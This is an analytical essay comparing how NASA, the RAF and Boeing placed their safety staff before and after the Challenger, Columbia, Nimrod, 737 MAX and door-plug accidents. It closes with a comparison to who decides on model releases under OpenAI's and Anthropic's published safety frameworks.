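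The safety staff's own failures were mostly in analyzing and reporting problems after they appeared. In the shuttle's first nine flights, only one of these O-rings showed damage or a leak. From the tenth flight to Challenger's, the twenty-fifth, more than half of the flights had such a problem. Spotting trends was part of the safety staff's job, but nobody did the analysis. It might have led them to a likely cause, which was that technicians had doubled the air pressure in leak tests of the joints. This sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. Most of Marshall's and Thiokol's problem reports also wrongly described the joint as having a reliable backup seal. After one flight came back with badly eroded rings, Marshall put a formal constraint on the next six launches but didn't tell senior shuttle managers outside Marshall.

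Dependence is only part of the explanation. In 1983 the shuttle programme stopped requiring centres such as Marshall to report most flight safety problems to the programme's managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's own director of safety proposed the change, and later said that the old rules weren't productive once the shuttle was in regular use. Congress had also created an independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The panel studied the shuttle for years, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever looked into the joint. The panel is a fairly clear example of the access problem, because its members were free to criticise NASA but had a very broad remit and little contact with the daily engineering work.

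The Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety throughout the agency. The administrator created the office in July 1986 but didn't give its head that authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits government bodies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, but NASA did not centralise funding for safety staff.

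### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

The shuttle programme bought safety services from the field centres, so its budget affected how much checking it got. The programme's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had one safety staff member. A division chief at Johnson held safety jobs for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch. At Kennedy, quality assurance staff worked for the directorate that prepared the shuttles, much as they had in 1986.

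As with Challenger, there was an upstream failure. Engineers had never stopped the tank from shedding foam, and over 22 years managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, about three quarters, because it couldn't redesign or replace the parts. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. In 2000, NASA also proposed a set of safety upgrades, then rejected or postponed nearly all of them.

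The later failure came during the flight, when engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. They relied on a computer model designed for objects about 400 times smaller than the piece of foam.

This time, safety staff were on the damage assessment team and attended the managers' meetings, but they were largely silent. The Board thought this was because they had no funding or analysis of their own, so the people they might have challenged almost always knew more than they did. It also found that NASA had separated its system safety engineers from its mainstream engineers, and that the safety engineers' work was too weak to affect designs. NASA's safety staff therefore had the disadvantages of both arrangements, since they depended on the programme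 for funding but had little part in its design work.

### The submarine comparison

The Board looked for a better model among organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. One example was SUBSAFE, a safety programme that the US Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE managers control cost and schedule, but they can't relax a safety requirement without approval from both the organisation that sets technical requirements and the one that checks compliance.

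Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion from research to disposal, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and senior headquarters staff regularly rotate into field jobs. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers have to critically examine the issue themselves.

The Board emphasised that safety at Naval Reactors is the job of the technical authority, the engineers responsible for the requirements, rather than a separate safety office. This is one way to resolve the conflict between independence and access, because these engineers know the design well, can refuse a change, and don't have to meet the project's deadline.

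The comparison can't show how much the structure contributes, because the Board picked these organisations for their good records. The Navy also trains people intensively, and SUBSAFE is relatively protected from budget cuts. The Board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. But NASA, whose arrangements the Board considered inferior, had lost a shuttle on two of the first 113 flights, or 1.8%. Crewed shuttles and uncrewed rockets are too different for this to show that NASA's structure was better, and the Air Force and commercial rockets may also have differed in many ways.

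The Board made two recommendations about placement:

1. An independent technical authority should set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counts as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle is ready to launch. It alone should be able to grant waivers. Its money should come directly from headquarters, and it should have no responsibility for cost or schedule.
2. The headquarters safety office should directly control all of the shuttle programme's safety staff and have its own budget.

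NASA first gave the technical authority to warrant holders, under the system that the MIT group simulated. Within a few years, NASA moved the authority to engineering, safety and medical staff at the field centres, with funding separate from the projects'. This keeps them close to the hardware, but they now work for centres that want their projects to succeed.

It is hard to tell whether the changes made the shuttle safer. BTW Media reports that an outside task group judged NASA to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that the Board wanted it to complete before flying again. But another large piece of foam broke off during the first flight, in July 2005. The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This record is only weak evidence that the new authority worked, because if the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights, the chance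 of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about two in three.

### Nimrod

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). One chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how the Ministry of Defence weakened its checks on whether aircraft were safe to fly.

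In the 1990s the RAF had a chief engineer, a very senior officer with overall responsibility for airworthiness. Five officers worked full time visiting the groups that looked after each type of aircraft and auditing their work. The chief engineer also questioned those in charge at formal reviews. One participant recalled that an officer would "get skinned alive" for being unprepared.

A defence review in 1998 led to years of cuts and reorganisation. General Sir Sam Cowan, the head of the new logistics organisation, was responsible for airworthiness there and also set a goal of cutting its costs by 20% in about five years, without first assessing how this might affect safety. By mid-2002 the organisation had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. The ministry abolished the chief engineer's post in 2000, and full airworthiness audits largely stopped until late 2005. The chief engineer had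 chaired a committee on the airworthiness of fixed-wing aircraft. By January 2004 an officer three ranks lower was chairing a meeting, and members were seriously discussing whether to abolish the committee.

The ministry also gave each type of aircraft a project team whose leader controlled budget, delivery and safety. George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, was also its project engineer, so the same person was responsible for meeting the schedule and budget and for checking safety. The document that gave him his powers covered airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs. Until 2005, none of his immediate managers was an engineer.

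Baber's team was responsible for the Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The aircraft had design flaws that long predated the cuts, and Haddon-Cave thought the safety case was the best chance to find them. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, but it missed the main dangers. The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

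Haddon-Cave (2017) later described a culture of "paper safety" in which military safety cases were long and obscure, the ministry routinely outsourced them to industry, and the people who operated the equipment had too little say. Auditors checked the process but not whether the conclusions were right. This may help explain why a 2004 audit called the Nimrod team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust".

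The original failure was in the aircraft's design. The reorganisation couldn't have caused the design flaws, but it may have made the RAF miss a late chance to find and remove them. There were also failures after the design stage, because nobody tracked trends in leaks or analysed past failures of the aircraft's ducts.

The case against the reorganisation is weaker for three of the ten changes that Haddon-Cave says diluted the ministry's airworthiness system. They came too late to have harmed the safety case, which the team finished by March 2005. The ministry removed a layer of senior oversight above Baber on 1 April 2005, ran down an office that analysed incident trends in about 2005, and moved an engineering policy post only in 2006. These changes could only have reduced the chance of catching the mistakes afterwards. A self-published critique, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*,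 disputes that the decline began in 1998. If it began earlier, the savings targets can explain less of it.

Haddon-Cave recommended a single airworthiness regulator for all three armed services, reporting directly to a senior civil servant in the ministry. It would take over duties scattered across many of the ministry's offices, and it would not be responsible for delivering aircraft or finding savings. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel (2017). The panel also reports that its 2014 predecessor judged the authority effective and fit for purpose, with room to improve. The 2017 panel included people from outside bodies such as the Civil Aviation Authority, but the authority's own director had requested the audit. A favourable audit of the regulator also doesn't show that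 fewer aircraft crash.

### Normal work

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) depends less on who paid the safety staff. She argues that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters mostly followed NASA's rules. When a flight came back with unexpected O-ring damage, they analysed it, found reasons to think the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded their decision through the usual reviews. This made the damage officially acceptable, so similar or slightly worse damage on a later flight seemed less alarming. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each step seemed reasonable at the time, but after several years they were flying with damage they would have refused to accept at the start.

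If Vaughan is right, an independent safety office might not have been enough to save Challenger, because it would probably have hired people with similar training, given them the same analyses and reached the same conclusions. The loss of Columbia also fits her account well, since managers had got used to foam strikes over 22 years. People who believed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for so long made a cruder version of the same mistake.

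But some Thiokol engineers had not got used to the damage, and they argued against the launch the night before. People with more power overruled them, which is closer to what the Rogers Commission described. The silence of Columbia's safety staff is harder to interpret. They may have been afraid to speak, known too little to object, or sincerely agreed that the foam was harmless. Independence would help most with fear, and a separate budget for analysis could help with lack of knowledge. Sincere agreement would call for people who hadn't learned to see foam strikes as normal.

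Structural reform can deal with part of Vaughan's problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which consulted her, proposed an authority that would decide what counted as an anomaly, so that the programme could no longer redefine a warning sign as routine. This works only if the authority's own staff don't gradually come to accept the same signs. Naval Reactors tries to prevent that through training, and had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident between 1996 and the Board's report. By contrast, the Board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers.

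### Starting from a disaster

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict. Inquiries are especially prone to this hindsight bias because investigators already know which part failed. Marshall's director of reliability told the Rogers Commission that the O-ring data "just jumps off the page at you", but by then he knew which data mattered. The Columbia board heard a briefing on hindsight bias, which may have made its members more careful, but they still knew the outcome. Haddon-Cave made some allowance for the bias in Baber's case. He thought it was unwise to let project leaders be their own engineers, but found it hard to criticise that decision except with hindsight.

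The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose that 80% (an invented figure) of organisations running dangerous technology make their safety staff depend on the people they check. Even if that dependence had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would all come from such organisations about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Finding dependent safety staff after three disasters is therefore weak evidence that the dependence contributed, unless we know how common it is in organisations that had no disaster. Wilkinson raises a related objection, that a paper by the MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson gives too much space to the Nimrod when judging whether safety cases work.

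The shuttle's 87 safe flights between the two accidents offer a partial comparison, because its safety staff depended on the programme for money then too. The Board found that in most cases the programme was extremely aggressive in reducing threats to safety. Financial dependence may have raised the risk on every flight, but it can't explain why NASA dealt with other hazards and missed the foam.

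The three inquiries are also not fully independent of one another. The Columbia board used the Rogers Commission's findings as a benchmark, and the Nimrod Review drew twelve parallels with Columbia, which Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* sets out. The parallels may be real, but investigators who have read that safety staff lacked independence in one accident are more likely to look for the same problem in the next.

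Inquiries may also favour new structures because a government can create an office and announce it, but it can't order engineers to be curious. The Columbia board considered recommending changes to management practices but thought they would be too limited. It also wouldn't recommend grounding the shuttle permanently, because it was committed to continuing human spaceflight. Haddon-Cave blamed constant reorganisation for much of the Nimrod's trouble, but he recommended a further reorganisation to simplify responsibilities.

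A less demanding option is to require organisations to assess how a change in structure or staffing might affect safety before they make it. British nuclear sites have had to do this since 2000, but the Ministry of Defence adopted a similar rule only in 2006. If the ministry had applied one in 1999, someone would have had to ask what would replace the chief engineer's audits.

Reviews written before the accidents are the evidence least open to hindsight. Besides the 1990 audit, an expert team warned NASA in 1999 that its safety organisation wasn't independent enough, and a task force said in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to stop a critical part of a mission. A team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet in 1998 warned that shrinking resources and heavy demands threatened safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as emotive "crew-room level" comment. However,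 the Nimrod team worried mainly about staffing and workload, and other reviewers were more reassuring. In 1996, NASA's advisory panel found that handing more of the shuttle's work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks. To judge how informative the warnings were, researchers would need to collect similar reviews from organisations that never had a disaster.

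## Boeing before and after the 737 MAX

Boeing is a closer match to an AI lab than NASA or the RAF because, unlike them, it has to sell its aircraft, and its own employees carry out many of the checks that decide whether an airliner is safe enough to sell. After two crashes, Boeing gave its engineers and safety staff new managers, and outside experts examined the results a few years later.

### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

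The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has to approve an airliner's design and make sure that each aircraft matches it. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers, as US law has allowed in some form since the 1920s. Since 2005, a company with enough expertise has been able to apply for an organization designation authorization, under which a group of its employees acts for the FAA. Boeing received one in 2009, and its group has more than 1,000 people, according to the FAA's 2024 expert panel report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

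These employees are called unit members. Typically, Boeing's design engineers assemble evidence that a system meets the rules. A unit member then reviews the evidence or witnesses a test, and can approve the system on the FAA's behalf. FAA staff oversee the unit and can keep important decisions for themselves.

While doing this work, a unit member is legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give unit members enough authority and make sure their other duties don't interfere. But they are safety staff embedded in the company, which pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

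While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit's lead administrator was a vice president in the division that builds and sells airliners. Boeing did not separate the unit's administration from its business divisions and design engineers until 2021.

### The flight-control software

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the aircraft into a dive.

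Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), their report, found that Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with any malfunction, although most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Relying on users is among the least effective safeguards in the hierarchy of controls, and these pilots hadn't been trained on MCAS. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot took more than ten to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic.

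Unit members knew about parts of the problem. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA and extra training for pilots. In 2016 a unit member raised concerns inside Boeing that MCAS might activate repeatedly and that faulty sensor data might affect it, both of which happened in the crashes. Colleagues dismissed or didn't thoroughly investigate some of the unit member's concerns, and the unit member didn't pass them on to the FAA.

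A checker with good access to the design noticed the hazard before certification, while Boeing could still have removed it. It isn't clear why the warning went no further. The checker may have feared the consequences of pursuing it, or may have been convinced by colleagues' answers, in which case more job protection wouldn't have helped.

Giving the work to the FAA's own engineers, who were not employed by Boeing, might not have been enough either. The committee's staff found several cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents thought that safety concerns would not be addressed, 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues didn't report problems.

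When the committee's staff read the old emails, they already knew which software had failed, so they may have made the 2016 warning look clearer than it was. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. There were also failures outside Boeing. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded the warning messages but not this remedy, so the next crew didn't know about it. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed often did much the same.

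### New reporting lines

Boeing's board set up a temporary committee in April 2019 to review how the company designed aircraft, and adopted its recommendations later that year. The main changes to placement over the next few years were as follows.

| Year | Change | Reporting line or role |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A permanent safety committee of the board | Oversees safety from design to manufacture and operation |
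| 2019 | All engineers moved into one engineering function | Answer to the chief engineer, who answers to the chief executive |
| 2019 | A product and services safety organisation | Its head answers to the chief engineer and the board's safety committee |
| 2021 | A chief aerospace safety officer | Answers to the chief engineer |
| 2021 | Unit members' administration separated from design teams and business divisions | Part of the chief aerospace safety officer's organisation |
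| 2022 | An ombudsperson for unit members | Gives neutral advice on concerns about their work |

Engineers no longer reported ultimately to the head of a business division, who had aircraft to sell. Boeing still kept its safety staff close to the engineers, as NASA did with its technical authority. The chief aerospace safety officer was two steps below the chief executive but reported to the manager in charge of every engineer who might have to change a design. Boeing also started technical reviews early in the design process, which could lead directly to more upstream work.

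The board also changed executives' pay. It could reclaim bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety, and its safety committee began to advise on pay. But product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. A larger share might not have helped much without a good measure of safety. For example, Boeing tracked how many employees had completed its safety training but not what they had learned.

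### What the expert panel found

In 2020, after the crashes, Congress required the FAA to appoint experts to review how well such arrangements worked. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys and interviewed more than 250 people from Boeing and the FAA. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and one member told the Senate Commerce Committee that nobody on the panel dissented.

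The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. It had also sent a clear message that they were independent. But the panel found several remaining weaknesses:

- Managers could still punish a unit member through pay or through the ranking used to decide furloughs.
- A unit member's company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA.
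- Some managers who decided on pay and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own staff.
- Some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently, or given them new assignments they hadn't asked for, after they raised concerns about interference. The panel didn't say how many. It asked Boeing for data on whether the company's measures to protect unit members were working, and Boeing provided none. There is therefore good evidence that the structure improved, but not that unit members' behaviour did.

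The protections for unit members' independence may also have limited their access to information. Some design engineers and unit members told the panel that they hesitated to discuss with each other whether a design met the rules, and some said that a heated discussion could look like interference. In some parts of Boeing, engineers couldn't exchange information openly with unit members during design, and the panel thought this might be hampering the work. It recommended that Boeing make clear that unit members could mentor designers and help them prepare their evidence without anyone exerting undue influence.

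Human-factors specialists study how people use equipment and how design can prevent their mistakes. When Boeing designed the 757 and 767, these specialists worked closely with pilots and engineers in Seattle and had a large part in designing the cockpits. Their influence declined over the years as Boeing reorganised, cut staff, dispersed its experts and moved its headquarters away. This is relevant to MCAS because some of Boeing's worst assumptions were about how pilots would react. Boeing was rebuilding the group when the panel visited, but the panel still found that human factors had too little influence given its importance to safety. The panel also heard concerns that the chief pilot had less authority than the chief engineer, and that pilots had no seat at some of the highest-level meetings.

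These findings depend heavily on what people were willing to tell the panel. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Employees who feared retaliation may have said less than they knew, while unit members in a dispute with a manager may have been especially keen to talk. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in September 2024 (FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

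### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the review panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening for an emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found nothing wrong with the flight-control software or any other part of the design that Boeing had reorganised itself to check. Four bolts were missing. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) and the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) give this sequence:

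1. The aircraft's body arrived at Boeing's factory with the bolts in place, but some nearby rivets needed repair.
2. On 18 September 2023, someone opened the plug so that workers could reach the rivets. This meant taking out the bolts.
3. Nobody created the record that Boeing required when workers removed a part.
4. Someone closed the plug the next day without the bolts, when none of the specialists in doors was on duty.
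5. Without a record, no inspector knew to check the plug. It crept upwards over later flights until it came off.

Boeing had known for years that workers had trouble with the instructions for removing parts. The instructions were more than 50 pages long, and more of the text covered when a record wasn't needed than when one was. Boeing revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and they came up in 16 cases of possible rule-breaking that Boeing or the FAA identified from 2018 to 2023.

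Boeing responded mostly with revisions, training sessions and reminders. From 2020 to 2023 it sent out 12 alerts about the instructions. One of them, sent eight weeks before someone opened the plug, reminded all employees how to document removals. These were weak remedies for a recurring problem, as was the New York hospital's re-emphasis of its sponge-counting policy.

Boeing had run a safety management system at the level of the company and its main divisions since June 2021, but didn't expect to extend it fully to the production lines until 2025. The NTSB interviewed 15 production workers, inspectors and front-line managers, including some contractors, and none could explain what the system was. Boeing began a formal risk assessment of part removals in June 2023, but hadn't finished it when the door plug blew out.

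After the MAX crashes, Boeing's changes to engineers' reporting lines and unit members' independence were mainly about design, and the new safety system reached the factory floor last. These facts partly support the conclusion that Boeing concentrated on design and neglected production. But the board committee's written mandate had covered manufacturing since 2019, and the trouble with the instructions began at least six years before the reorganisation. The NTSB didn't find that the reorganisation had drawn attention away from the factory.

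The accidents were also linked through the workforce, as the MAX's design failure helped create the conditions for a production failure a few years later. After regulators grounded the MAX, Boeing cut production and lost many experienced employees, and the pandemic made this worse. In 2022 Boeing hired quickly to raise output again, often taking people who had never worked in manufacturing. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of workers with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25% and 30% in a decade. Boeing didn't assess how this change might affect safety, the kind of assessment British nuclear sites have to make.

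The FAA missed the problem too. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 possible violations at the factory, none of which mentioned the instructions for removing parts. The agency generally destroyed records of closed cases after five years, which made it harder to spot a problem that had lasted ten years.

### What changed in the factory

The FAA increased its inspections and stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production beyond 38 aircraft a month. In October 2025 the agency raised the limit to 42 after reviewing the production lines (Fortune (2025)). In May 2026 it supported a second increase, to 47, according to AviationPros. Boeing's chief executive expected to reach that rate within a couple of months (Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026)).

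The production limit made commercial pressure partly favour safety, because Boeing could build more aircraft only if the regulator was satisfied with its factory. The limit's early effect is hard to judge because production in 2024 was well below it anyway.

Boeing also changed how the factory worked. An aircraft can no longer move to the next position on the line with important work unfinished unless staff have assessed the risk and planned how to reduce it. New members of the door team have to perform each task ten times under supervision. Boeing's software now lets only specially trained workers start a removal record, though this wouldn't by itself stop someone from removing a part without one. The response that acts at the earliest stage is a redesign of the plug to help ensure that workers close it completely. In 2025, the NTSB recommended that the FAA, after certifying the new design,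 require airlines to fit it to existing aircraft.

The FAA has also done more of the design work itself. When it approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, in August 2026, it said that its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety and human factors (FAA (2026)). A weakness like the one in MCAS would fall within those areas. This should make the FAA less dependent on Boeing's unit members for the most important judgements, but the FAA needs enough experts to do the work, and the 2024 panel heard that it was struggling to keep experienced staff.

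### The accountable executive

Boeing chose most of its new structure itself, but aviation also has a general rule about who should be responsible for safety. The international standard is Annex 19, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under it, a company with a safety management system names an accountable executive and appoints a safety manager to run the system. In the American version, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, the accountable executive has final authority over the company's certified operations and controls the money and staff for them. The managers who run the safety system must report to that executive regularly.

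Part 5 makes the person who controls the budget answer for safety as well, whereas the Columbia board wanted to separate safety from cost and schedule. It lets the company decide where to place its safety managers. An executive who takes the duty seriously can pay for a redesign without persuading anyone else. But people responsible for the Nimrod were also in charge of both safety and budgets, so the arrangement helps only if the person in charge hears about the risks and is willing to spend money on them.

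Part 5 originally covered airlines. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended it to other operators and to many designers and manufacturers from 28 May 2024. According to Alberts (2024), a presentation by an FAA official, it now covers companies that hold both the design and production approvals for the same aircraft, engine or propeller, and many that license a design to or from someone else. Companies that make only replacement parts can join a voluntary programme instead (FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*).

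Boeing has 36 months to comply, until May 2027. When the FAA first asked manufacturers about such a rule in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. In 2015 Boeing promised to adopt a safety management system as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification failures. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020, but because it was voluntary, the agency's inspectors had not audited it before the door plug blew out. Most of the people the NTSB interviewed had not yet been trained in how such systems work.

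Under the new rule, FAA staff must approve a manufacturer's plan for a safety management system, verify that the manufacturer has built it, and then evaluate how it operates (FAA's *Implementation Plan Approval, Verification, and Evaluation of Safety Management Systems* (2024)). The evaluation matters most for Boeing, whose system already looked sound on paper in 2020.

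## Who decides on safety at AI labs, according to their own documents

Like Boeing, the leading AI labs carry out many of their own safety checks. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy covering which severe risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model becomes dangerous enough. In these frameworks, the companies also name the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

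The frameworks show where each company has chosen to place the power to stop a model, though they are promises, and practice can differ, as it did with Boeing's safety management system. Both frameworks normally leave the final decision with the chief executive. They differ more in who else has to agree, and in how much the overseers learn and when.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a decision to release a potentially dangerous model goes through four steps:

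1. Staff test what the model can do and write reports on its abilities and on the safeguards against misuse.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company, judges how much risk would remain. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions for the release.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
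4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision.

The advisory group isn't very independent. Company leadership appoints its chair and its members. Members serve one-year terms and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, so a member who often opposed releases could be gone within a year without being dismissed. The director of Naval Reactors, by comparison, serves for at least eight years. The group also has no stop authority, since leadership can decide without its participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group can't "filibuster".

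The group has one power of approval, over threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. This power may be important because staff design their tests around the threat models. If the group leaves out a danger, nobody might look for it.

The arrangement seems to favour access over independence. Company leaders should know more about its models than outsiders would, and may hear about problems early. But OpenAI doesn't name the members in the framework or bar people who run research or product teams from joining, so a member could be judging their own team's model.

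Under another rule, the group should try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group might therefore favour downstream measures, because adding a filter will usually disrupt a launch less than retraining a model. This effect may be weak, because OpenAI also accepts upstream safeguards such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and the group can recommend longer-term investments for future models.

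Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold very sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out if the chief executive overruled the group. That possibility may restrain the chief executive more than the group's formal powers do, at least while the company needs to keep researchers who care about safety.

### OpenAI's board committee

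The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI introduced in 2024 as head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The committee would now have five members if nobody has left.

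Kolter doesn't sit on the company's own board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Christiano's position is similar. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is a non-voting observer at the company. Both men therefore receive information about the business but have no vote on how to run it. They still have some connection to its commercial success, because the foundation they help govern owns a significant stake in the company.

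The foundation has considerable formal powers. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, the foundation now has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt a model's release. It also has the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Fortune reports that the company has formally committed to putting safety ahead of financial considerations in safety and security decisions. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

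People outside OpenAI's management have stop authority, but they have to know when to use it. NASA's independent advisory panel apparently never examined Challenger's faulty joint. OpenAI's committee is better equipped in some ways. It can require reports from management, and Christiano should be able to ask good questions about training because he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

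However, in the framework, OpenAI doesn't give the committee its own staff or testing budget. If the committee depends on management's analysis, it could know less than the people it oversees, as Columbia's safety staff did. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

### A second OpenAI framework for regulators

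In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It mainly adds legal responsibilities to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach. Within the group, OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland is the provider of the most capable models in the EU, and its directors oversee their "systemic" risks, meaning severe, large-scale harms.

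Two boards now have some responsibility for the same models. The Irish directors could become a useful second check, since their company has to comply with the European code. But OpenAI doesn't explain what they could do if they objected to a release that the chief executive had approved. For details of how it makes such decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the older framework, which gives the Irish board no role. Each board could also assume that the other had examined a problem, as the two ministries did in Walkerton.

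The newer document makes some decisions easier to check later, because OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. A reviewer could compare these reasons with what happened. If the risk is too high, OpenAI can't deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk, but its own staff still judge what level is acceptable.

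The heads of OpenAI's safety systems and preparedness teams and several other executives can propose changes to this document, and the legal department manages the process. OpenAI presents important changes to both boards "for oversight", which doesn't clearly require their approval. Leadership also decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after a recommendation from the advisory group. The people bound by the rules can therefore change them unless the board steps in.

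### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic organises its decisions around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out the following procedure:

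1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak arguments. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the board.

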